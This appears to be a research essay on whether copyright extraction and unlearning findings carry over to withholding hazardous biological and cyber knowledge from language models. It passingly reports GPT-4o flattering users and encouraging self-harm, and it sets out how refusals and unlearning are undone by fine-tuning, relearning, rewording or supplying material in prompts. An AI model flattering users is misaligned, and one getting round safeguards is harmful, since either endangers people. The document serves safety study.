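# Lessons from copyright extraction research for containing hazardous biological and cyber knowledge

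## How models hold text and technical knowledge, and how either can be withheld

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn is material that someone would rather they did not pass on. A model may recite long stretches of a copyrighted novel, or help a user carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure or break into a computer network. Researchers who study copyright have measured how much text they can extract from models and how well various attempts to block or erase it work. Researchers who worry about biological and cyber attacks seem to face the same problem with different material, and they already use many of the same tools. Do the tools that suit copyrighted text also work on hazardous knowledge?

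### What a model holds

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, and these determine what the model outputs. Training happens in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe for policymakers in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of data, for example to read medical scans or refuse certain requests, and takes much less computing power. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and researchers have found that knowledge hard to remove later (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model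 Risk Management*, 2026).

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and retrain a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from one site alone, according to Casper and colleagues.

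*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that nobody can look up a document in a model's weights the way they could look up a row in a database. Some training text nevertheless survives in the weights almost word for word. Memorization is the storing of a particular piece of training text in the weights, and extraction is getting the model to output that text, exactly or nearly so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs.

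Extraction is the usual test for memorization, but a model's weights may hold a passage even if no one can extract it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a book passage can count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, even though the model's chance of producing it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>, too low to observe by repeated prompting. The evidence for memorization is that the model gives even lower probabilities to text outside its training data.

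That comparison is a negative control, meaning the same measurement run on material the model cannot have learned, to show how often it gives a false positive. Short phrases can match by chance, so the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens (the word fragments that models work in), or about 37 words. Even a long match can mislead. As Cooper points out, a chatbot repeating the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on request is not evidence of memorization if the request contained the line. Some legal scholars doubt that extraction shows anything about the weights, since so much depends on the prompt. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) answers that a properly validated procedure rules out the prompt as the source. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the validation. With those precautions, researchers have extracted nearly all of that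 novel from one open-weight model, although models memorize far less than all of their training data, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes.

Knowing a subject is different from memorising a text about it. A student can memorise a chemistry textbook and still fail an exam with questions that aren't in the book, while another can pass without being able to quote a line. Most of what a useful model learns is knowledge of the subject, drawn from patterns across many documents rather than from any particular one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine that a developer trains a model on someone's worked mathematical solutions without permission, then blocks it from answering the questions in that set. The model may still solve hard problems of the same type. If it can do so only because of the unauthorised data, that data still influences the model, and Yoon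 and colleagues call the remaining ability a derived capability.

For people worried about attacks, the derived capability is usually all that matters. The material is mostly dual-use knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that serves both legitimate work and attacks. Their ultimate concern is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a task beyond what other tools allow. A model could quote a paper perfectly and provide no uplift if the paper is free to download.

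### Four places to withhold it

A developer can withhold material by removing it from the training data, altering the weights after training, training the model not to disclose it, or placing safeguards around the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, covers all four approaches for biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and is fairly frank about the weaknesses of each.

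In data filtering, the earliest method, developers leave chosen material out of the training data, typically using lists of telltale terms and a smaller model that flags suspect documents. Deciding how much to remove is difficult. Research on pathogens helps people make vaccines, so a filter that drops all of it makes the model worse at medicine. A filter that drops too little may fail less obviously, since a model can sometimes gain a worrying ability by inference from documents that each looked harmless.

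Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. It takes far less computation than retraining from scratch and could be more precise, but modest effort can often reverse it. In relearning, a little further training brings back supposedly unlearned material. This is one reason to be careful with good results on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

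In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of declining a type of request, or reward it for declining, until it does so reliably. This training isn't meant to change what the model knows, so the ability to answer remains, and users keep finding wordings that get past the training.

The last group of measures changes the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with an interface, web access and filters. An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks it if it matches something forbidden. Access rules limit who may use which functions, for instance by requiring a check that a user is a biologist at a real institution. Filters miss some bad requests and block some good ones. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter has to recognise Spider-Man in order to block him, so a developer who removes the character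 from the model will probably need to add him back to the system.

Most published methods fall clearly at one of the four points, but the method in *DETER* (2026) falls partly at the first and partly at the second. *DETER* describes experiments that suppress a topic during pretraining, in addition to filtering, with ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

### What is left once the weights are public

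Once a model's weights are released, its developer can no longer enforce the safeguards that sit outside them. People who run the weights on their own machines decide whether to run the filter too, and the developer can't check their identities or watch for abuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still recommends shipping filters with open models. Filters prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give honest developers something to build on, but they won't stop anyone who wants to remove them.

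Access rules can still delay the publication of a model's weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then broadened access, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. Once the weights were public, the access rules no longer had any effect.

Refusal and unlearning are changes to the weights, so a downloaded copy of the model includes them. But fine-tuning can remove both, and it can unintentionally weaken refusals even when someone is only adapting the model to an ordinary task. Not every attacker needs the skill to remove them. Tse and colleagues observe that one competent team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

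Filtering offers the strongest protection, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned, but there are two ways around it. Someone can teach the model the missing material, which takes data and effort. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the open-research group EleutherAI, found that models trained on filtered data resisted this much better than models with fixes applied later. Someone can also include the material in the prompt, since filtering limits what the weights hold but has little effect on the model's ability to read.

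Tamper resistance is how hard it is to undo a safeguard by changing an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make this laborious.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a model from showing material that its weights still hold, while removal changes the weights so that they no longer hold it. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to make its model stop quoting a children's book. The developer could filter out responses that match the book's text, train the model to reply that it can't quote copyrighted works, or adjust the weights so that the book's sentences become very unlikely. With any of these methods, a user who asks for the first chapter no longer gets it, but the chapter may still be in the weights.

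The cleanest way to remove a book is to train a new model on the same data without it. Researchers call this the gold standard, and although it is usually too expensive for a large model, it is still a useful benchmark for other methods. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is close to indistinguishable from that retrained model. Most of the literature uses the word more loosely, for attempts at either removal or suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the methods, explains that many aim only for suppression because true removal would often mean modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may harm the model's other capabilities.

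A model that withholds material can look the same from the outside as one that no longer holds it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, therefore sorts methods into three levels. At the lowest level, the model only stops producing the material under ordinary questioning. At the middle level, the weights hold the material more weakly. At the highest level, the model behaves like one that never had it. The survey places most of the common training-based methods at the lowest level and regards the highest as an open challenge for large models.

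A model retrained without the book would still have trained on reviews of it, and could probably name the hero and guess at the ending. If a model refuses every question about the book, someone has most likely suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Even deciding what to remove is hard. A publisher's request names a book, but the training data contain copies, extracts, quotations in essays and near-duplicates on fan sites, scattered among trillions of words. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) used songs and books to test ways of turning such a request into a list of passages. The obvious method, searching for matching text, often produced lists that suppressed the requested text only weakly. A method that took account of how the test would work suppressed it almost completely, but damaged the model's handling of texts outside the request and, in some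 models, general abilities as well.

A publisher can point to a specific book, and copyright protects the author's expression but not the ideas or facts in it. If a model can summarise the plot but can't recite the chapters, the publisher has most of what it could ask for. With a hazardous laboratory method, the exact wording hardly matters, and the main concern is that the model could summarise the method.

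### Three positions

People disagree about how much that reversal matters, and there are three main positions. The first is that the findings carry over, because the same training puts novels and technical knowledge into the same weights, so what copyright research has learned about hiding and removing text should also hold for technical knowledge. The second is that the problems differ in kind, because a recited passage is a specific string of words from a specific source, while an ability draws on patterns from countless documents and can't be defined by a list of texts. The third, which is compatible with either of the others, is that partial containment is enough for both, because a safeguard works if recovering the material takes more effort or money than most of the people who want it can or will spend.

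## The case that the copyright findings carry over

Pretraining works the same way on a page of a novel and a page of a virology paper, adjusting the model's weights to make the words on the page more probable. Copyright researchers can study the result unusually well because they can compare a model's output with the original book word for word. They have found that the weights hold more text than ordinary use reveals, that a model may still hold a book it refuses to recite, and that people can bypass or undo the safeguards developers add after training. Someone who thinks these findings carry over would argue that none of them depends on the text being a novel. A developer whose model refuses to discuss pathogens therefore has little reason to feel safe, and would do better to keep hazardous material out of the training data.

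The evidence about books is strong, and it took researchers several years to build up.

### From 600 passages to gigabytes

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can memorize particular passages even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well as its training text. Until then, many people had assumed that large language models memorized very little, because such a small gap normally means that a model has learned general patterns rather than particular examples. The researchers examined 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some came from a single training document.

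The figure of 600 is a minimum, and probably a very low one, though some people have since quoted it as the total GPT-2 had memorized. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the team checked each candidate by hand and had little reason to continue once it had made its point.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, had access to the models' training data, so they could test known passages instead of searching for suspicious outputs. They found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Longer prompts revealed more memorization. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model of that size completed 33% of passages exactly when given the preceding 50 tokens, and 65% when given 450.

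All of these were raw models, which continue whatever text they receive. ChatGPT had been trained further to act as an assistant, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got it to output training data at 150 times its normal rate. They also extracted gigabytes of training text from open models. They concluded that the further training does not eliminate memorization. Carlini points out that most of the text extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate found all over the internet, but that reflects what the model had memorized and doesn't make the safeguard any stronger.

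### How probable is a passage?

The usual test gave the model one attempt at each passage and had it always choose the most probable token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed why this misses much of what a model has memorized. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens right, then chose a wrong token that was more probable than the right one, and the rest of its output diverged from the passage. When the model could also choose less probable tokens, as chatbots normally do, the full passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing in each attempt, or about one in six.

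Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. A model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage, *p*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

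1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table works this out for a passage of 50 tokens, on the simplifying assumption that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | *p* for the whole passage | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 99% |
| 0.5 | about 10<sup>−15</sup> | about one in a trillion |

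Small differences in the chance of getting each token right become enormous over 50 tokens. A model that gets each token right half the time is doing far better than chance, but it will practically never produce the whole passage. The most important case for safety testing is a model that gets each token right 90% of the time. It produces the passage about once in 194 attempts, so a tester who tried once would almost certainly report that the model couldn't produce it. A popular service using that model would produce the passage for somebody fairly soon if enough people gave it the same opening.

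Researchers who have the weights can calculate *p* directly from the model's probabilities instead of making all those attempts, which makes it practical to test a whole book.

A rare successful extraction matters more if the user can recognise it. A thief can find out whether a credit card number works, so one correct number among a thousand wrong ones may be enough. But someone who doesn't own a copy of a novel can't tell which of a thousand versions of a paragraph is the real one.

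### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this approach on 14 open-weight models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random, and for the other half chose works connected with a lawsuit against Meta, along with some popular and obscure titles. They went through each book in overlapping passages and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000, and a book's coverage was the share of its text that fell within extracted passages.

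Most models, even the largest, had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had higher coverage on more books than any other model in the study, but its coverage of most books was still below 2%.

The exceptions include George Orwell's *1984*, which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost entirely, and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, of which it had memorized about 96%. About 43% of *Harry Potter* was in passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing on a single attempt. The model also generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages from only the novel's first few words, with differences mainly in spacing, capitalization and similar details. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

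How much of a book was memorized also varied widely between models. With a stricter threshold of 1 in 100, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in the similarly sized Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in the much smaller Pythia 12B, although all three had trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of about the same size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorized 4% and 6%. By contrast, coverage of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model at the 1 in 100 threshold.

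A low average extraction rate can hide works that a model has memorized in full. In random passages from across Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%, and AI companies have cited rates like this in court to describe memorization as a rare bug. The rate is accurate, but the same model has memorized all of *1984*. A low average would also be poor reassurance about hazardous material, because the worry there is about a small part of the training data.

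The results also depended on how much preceding text the model received. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied much longer openings. Coverage of other books hardly changed, so the longer openings did not make all text easier to produce.

These are older open-weight models without a company's filters. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that in 2025, four commercial models with safeguards also produced near-verbatim text from books. The amount ranged from nearly all of *Harry Potter* in one case to part of its first chapter in another.

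### Why some texts stick

Repetition is the best-documented cause. In the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, models rarely recited passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies. Earlier research reviewed in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication, found that removing exact duplicates reduces verbatim memorization about tenfold. Near-duplicates contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact ones. This probably explains much of the pattern in the books, because people often quote and repost popular novels online.

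Larger models also memorize more. Within one family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points in their repetition-heavy sample. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model that had trained on the passages. Most of the difference must therefore come from memorization.

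It is hard to tell why a finished model memorized a text, because a text that appears thousands of times may also be simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and randomly assigning book passages, biographies and test questions to appear in the training data between zero and 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so a model memorizes a password that appears once better if the collection is small. Models could also forget a text that appeared early in training and not again. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive material in a larger collection and placing it early in training. Their largest models had 8 billion weights and trained on about a thirtieth as much text as Llama 3, so the exact amounts may not hold at commercial scale.

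Nobody can yet predict which books a model will memorize. Meta trained three generations of Llama on Books3, and each generation typically memorized more of particular books than the previous one did at a similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, but the developers haven't published enough to identify which ones.

### From books to hazardous knowledge

Carlini has already seen people apply findings of this kind to another field, and he was unhappy with the result. He and his colleagues were studying privacy. They looked for phone numbers and addresses rather than literature, prompted models in hostile ways to find the worst case, and reported minimum amounts. Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases then cited the work as evidence about creative works and typical use. Carlini thinks they can safely conclude from it only that models sometimes output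 training data. For anything more, he tells them to collect evidence on their own question.

Some of his objections have less force here. People who worry about attacks care about the worst case as much as privacy researchers do, and a minimum is useful to them because a single leak may be enough to cause harm. But his point about the material applies in full. None of the studies described so far tested for hazardous knowledge, so each claim in the argument has to be checked separately.

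**The weights hold more than the outputs reveal.** For text, this is about as well established as anything in the field. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested it for facts in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who is married to whom, to three small open-weight models and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how reliably each model ranked right answers above wrong ones, once using only the probabilities observable from outside and once using a simple classifier trained to interpret the network's internal activity. The internal measure showed more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer ranked first on the internal measure even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

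So hidden knowledge isn't limited to recited text. But in those extreme cases the classifier could pick out the right answer only because the researchers had added it to the list. Recognising an answer is a weaker ability than supplying it, and someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model. These were also isolated facts about spouses and record labels. A laboratory method involves many facts and judgements in the right order, and it is an assumption that models have hidden abilities of that kind.

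Some of what the weights hold may be impractical for anyone to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* finds evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. However, a low probability doesn't always prevent extraction. An earlier paper by the same group, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), found that passages with a probability near 1 in 1,000 can often come out almost verbatim on the first attempt.

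The formula gives the chance of one exact string, but a correct explanation can be worded in countless ways, and its chance is the sum over all of them. A tiny *p* for one wording therefore doesn't show that the model can't explain the point. If anything, people who worry about hazardous knowledge should be more cautious about reading a failed test as reassurance.

**A model's refusal is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.** This finding carries over best because it rests mostly on logic that isn't specific to books. An unsuccessful attempt rules out very little beyond that attempt, as the longer openings from *Beloved* showed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* makes the same point about its own test, which limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorization but not how much memorization they miss.

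However, a refusal isn't evidence that a model has the knowledge either. A model that has learned to decline every question about a pathogen will also decline the ones it couldn't have answered. Researchers can determine whether a model has memorized a novel by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the novel's text with those it assigns to text it never saw. Showing that a refusing model holds dangerous knowledge requires an equivalent test, and copyright research doesn't supply one.

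**People can undo safeguards that developers add after training.** The evidence for text includes the ChatGPT results, the commercial models that recited books, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought back long recitation. Relearning is the counterpart for hazardous knowledge, so both fields seem to share this weakness in their safeguards.

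The consequences of a failure may differ, though. A failed copyright safeguard lets the model reproduce a novel's text, which anyone with a copy can confirm. If a safeguard on hazardous knowledge fails, the model's answers may be right, subtly wrong or no better than a textbook. Whether that failure matters depends on uplift, which none of the extraction studies measured.

**Material is best kept out of the training data from the start.** For text, the support is again strong, because a model evidently can't reproduce a book it wasn't trained on. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In the book they report in most detail, the most probable passage, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of appearing.

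Making sure that a model never saw a text is hard. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could still recite text from four small areas of the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes. The model had almost certainly learned these passages from other sources, so removing every copy of Coates's book from the training data would not stop it from reciting them.

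For a novelist this hardly matters, because the model recited famous quotations and not the rest of the book. Hazardous knowledge is unlikely to divide so neatly. A specialised paper may appear only once or twice in the training data, and the findings on repetition suggest that a model would seldom recite it. But the science behind the paper may appear in thousands of textbooks and articles, each in its own words, so the same findings give little reason to expect that removing the paper would keep the model from learning the subject. Wei and colleagues showed that dilution works for particular inserted texts, but it is only a guess that an ability drawn from a whole literature would fade in the same way.

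Research on computer code gives some idea of how large the problem could be. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model given extra training on a collection of code with a reference model that was not. The first model reproduced 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2%. About three-quarters of the apparent memorization would therefore have occurred without the extra training, either because the functions were simple enough for a competent programmer to write the same way or because they had already appeared in pretraining. The functions were ordinary and not hazardous, and the percentages are small. But in technical work the task often determines much of the wording, so a model can produce a text without having trained on that particular copy. To keep out an ability, a developer would have to remove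 whatever else the model could work it out from, and the copyright studies don't show how much that is or what else the model would lose.

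## The case that reciting text and having a technical ability are different problems

People who doubt that the copyright findings apply to dangerous technical knowledge think such knowledge is more like knowing how to bake bread than like a novel. Researchers can compare a model's output with the text of a novel, but there is no single text for baking bread. Thousands of cookbooks and websites explain it in different words, and a model trained on them can explain it in words that appear in none of them. Dangerous technical knowledge, in their view, also comes from many sources and is still useful when reworded, and a model may be able to work out a missing part from material that nobody would think of removing.

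### A recipe and a dish

Suppose a cookbook author wants a model to stop giving away her recipe for cheese soufflé. A tester could give the model the first lines and see whether it continues in her words. If it does so for long enough, it has memorized the recipe. But this is little evidence of whether it understands cooking, because a model could recite the line about folding in the egg whites gently without being able to predict what happens if the cook stirs them hard.

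The tester could instead ask how to make a cheese soufflé, and check the method rather than the wording. A good answer would show that the model knows the method, but it wouldn't show where the model learned it. Her book is one of a great many sources, and the answer would probably be just as good if the developer had never trained the model on it.

A third test is to ask the model about a problem that the book doesn't mention, such as an oven that runs cool or a kitchen with only a wide, shallow dish. A model that gives sound advice here can apply what it has learned. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring the ability to cook, although a person still has to carry out the advice.

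If the developer stops the model from reciting the recipe, the model fails the first test but does as well as before on the other two. That gives the author most of what she wanted, but it would achieve almost nothing if soufflés were dangerous.

### The same fact in other words

Even a single fact can remain accessible after unlearning if the question takes a different form. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make a model forget facts about 200 famous people. One method trained the model to respond to direct questions about them with refusals such as "I don't know". This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. A model that no longer gives Stephen King's year of birth when asked directly may still pick 1947 from a list.

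Another method made whole passages about each person less probable. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 49% on the fill-in-the-blank questions, but by 20% on the multiple-choice ones. Ye and colleagues think this is because the training suppressed the answer itself, "1947", but not the letter A that stands for it in a multiple-choice question.

Some of the difference may arise because a multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. But a year of birth is also a very simple fact, and there are few ways to ask for it. A laboratory technique can come up in a request for instructions, a question about why something failed, or a comparison of two pieces of equipment. Rewording would probably cause more trouble there, though this experiment didn't test it.

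Ye and colleagues propose a different method that changes what the model associates with a name. If the model treats "Stephen King" as if it meant Donald Trump, it gets King's details wrong however the question is worded. In their tests, this worked much better than the usual methods. The method suits a target with a name, but it is less clear what a developer would redirect when the target is a skill that people can describe without naming it.

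### Working it out from what remains

A model might forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the facts that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both, so the sibling relationship can still be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning, and reserves "deep unlearning" for cases where the remaining facts no longer imply the missing one.

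Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turned the idea into a method. For each target fact, they search the model for chains of other facts that lead to it, discard the chains that don't really imply it, and choose the least costly set of facts whose removal breaks every remaining chain. They treat a chain as only as strong as its weakest link. If *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in a fact *t*, then the strength of a chain *P* is

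*C*(*P*) = the smallest *u*(*t*) among the facts in *P*

Deep unlearning succeeds when neither the model's confidence in the target nor the strength of any chain leading to it exceeds a chosen threshold. Superficial unlearning applies this threshold only to the model's confidence in the target.

The test used facts from the *Harry Potter* books and two recent open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights. When only the target facts were removed, the models could still reliably infer them from the facts that remained. Breaking the chains of facts that led to the targets made the models forget more deeply, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact.

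The method can break only the chains of facts it finds. Wang and colleagues report that the models' own answers leave some out, so the researchers also look for clues in the models' internal activity. To hide that two people are siblings, the developer also has to remove something true about their parents. That is a small loss in a fictional family, but hiding a chemistry fact this way would mean removing other true facts about chemistry.

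*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) uses the term "forget-closure" for everything that would have to be removed for a model to lose a piece of knowledge. For a theorem, this includes every statement and paraphrase of it, the intermediate results behind it, and any chain of reasoning that leads to it. Yang proposes removing a theorem's closure and checking whether the model can prove it again from basic axioms. The proposal, which comes without experiments, is meant to test whether models can make real discoveries, not to contain knowledge. But a model that passed would have recovered a result that someone concerned with containment would want to withhold. The test also suggests that the closure depends on the model, since one that reasons better can reach the same result from less. A list of documents to remove may therefore be long enough for one model but too short for its successor.

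Models can also make inferences during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements giving distances and directions between a city identified only as "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris, name its country and answer questions about the local food, without being shown any of the distances again. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested, but the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

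A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), gave models descriptions of fictional chatbots and later tested whether they could tell which chatbot had produced some sample replies. GPT-4o could do this for some of the behaviours, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. Today's best models are well ahead of all those tested, so they can probably infer more. But thousands of distances to a single city leave only one possible answer, whereas clues to a laboratory method are scattered through a scientific literature and are much less clear-cut. Neither experiment shows that a model would combine such clues into a method.

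### Documents, inferences and outputs

Bogen and colleagues base a general argument about unlearning on the difference between what a model has read and what it can work out. They call anything that appears in the training data, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number, observed information. Latent information is what the model can derive without having read it. If one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can derive that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. They call the more complicated combinations "higher-order concepts", such as Spider-Man, gravity and the ability to reason mathematically. They admit that they can't say exactly where an inference becomes a concept.

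A developer can remove information that appears in the training data and retrain the model without it. If the model instead infers the information, there is no document containing it to remove, and no obvious rule for deciding which other documents support the inference. Preventing an output is a third goal, since a model retrained without a document may still produce something very similar. A developer who pursues one of these goals may therefore make little progress on the others.

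Their copyright example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had taken photographs at places like Disney World and released them under those licences. The developers could have removed more pictures, but a model that couldn't draw any cartoon mouse would also be unable to draw the many that Disney doesn't own. Blocking outputs is no more precise, because courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the original and whether the use is fair, as a parody may be, and no program can settle those questions for every picture.

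For safety, Bogen and colleagues accept that developers can sensibly remove some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most of the difficulty comes from harmless material. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone wants a model that doesn't know high-school chemistry. Users can also put the missing material into the prompt, as *UnUnlearning* (2024) describes. How much an answer helps also depends on who receives it, because someone who already has most of what they need may be missing one detail that looks harmless.

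This argument from principle shows that removing documents can't guarantee safe outputs, but not how often removal would fail in practice. Removal can still be worthwhile without a guarantee, and Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable efforts may be enough for some legal purposes. But their argument does mean that a successful deletion doesn't prove an ability has gone.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reach a similar view from the safety side. They think unlearning suits privacy best, because a request to delete personal data identifies particular records. Knowledge spread over many documents is harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. Abilities that come from combining several basic skills are among the hardest to remove, because nobody can trace them to particular documents.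 Even successful removal may make a model less safe, because a model that no longer understands a security flaw may write code that contains it. Barez and colleagues give reasons for these expectations but don't measure how often models rebuild what someone has removed.

Some researchers have responded by trying to remove a concept's harmful uses rather than the concept itself. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a test for unlearning methods, pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept and requires a method to prevent the first and preserve the second, so a method that erases the concept fails. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is hard because hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so a change aimed at one spreads through the shared weights and damages the other.

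### What copyright leaves free

Copyright law provides some of the best support for the second position, because it leaves methods free as well as ideas and facts. The US Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the case of Nash, an author who sued the broadcaster CBS over a television show that he said had copied his research on the gangster John Dillinger. The court held that he could own his telling of the story, but that anyone could use the facts and his theories about them.

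How much copyright protects a work depends on how much of it is expression, and Haviv and colleagues describe this protection as ranging from thin to thick. A news article that mainly reports facts has thin protection, so copying a distinctive paragraph may infringe, but reporting the same facts in other words doesn't. A novel has thick protection, so someone who rewrites every sentence may still infringe by taking its characters and story structure.

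A paper describing a laboratory method would normally have thin copyright protection. Copyright law permits a model to explain the method clearly in new words, and exists partly to encourage such explanations. A copyright safeguard could therefore work perfectly on the paper and still let through the explanation that people worried about attacks want to prevent.

The distinction between reciting text and having an ability is less clear where copyright protection is thick, as it can be for characters. An image generator can draw a recognisable Super Mario in poses and scenes that match no picture in its training data, and the result may infringe. Owners of characters therefore have much the same problem as people worried about attacks, because both are concerned with a concept learned from many sources, which a search for matching passages won't find. If any copyright research is a good model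 for hazardous knowledge, it may be the work on characters rather than the much larger body of work on recited text.

### Two warnings about borrowed results

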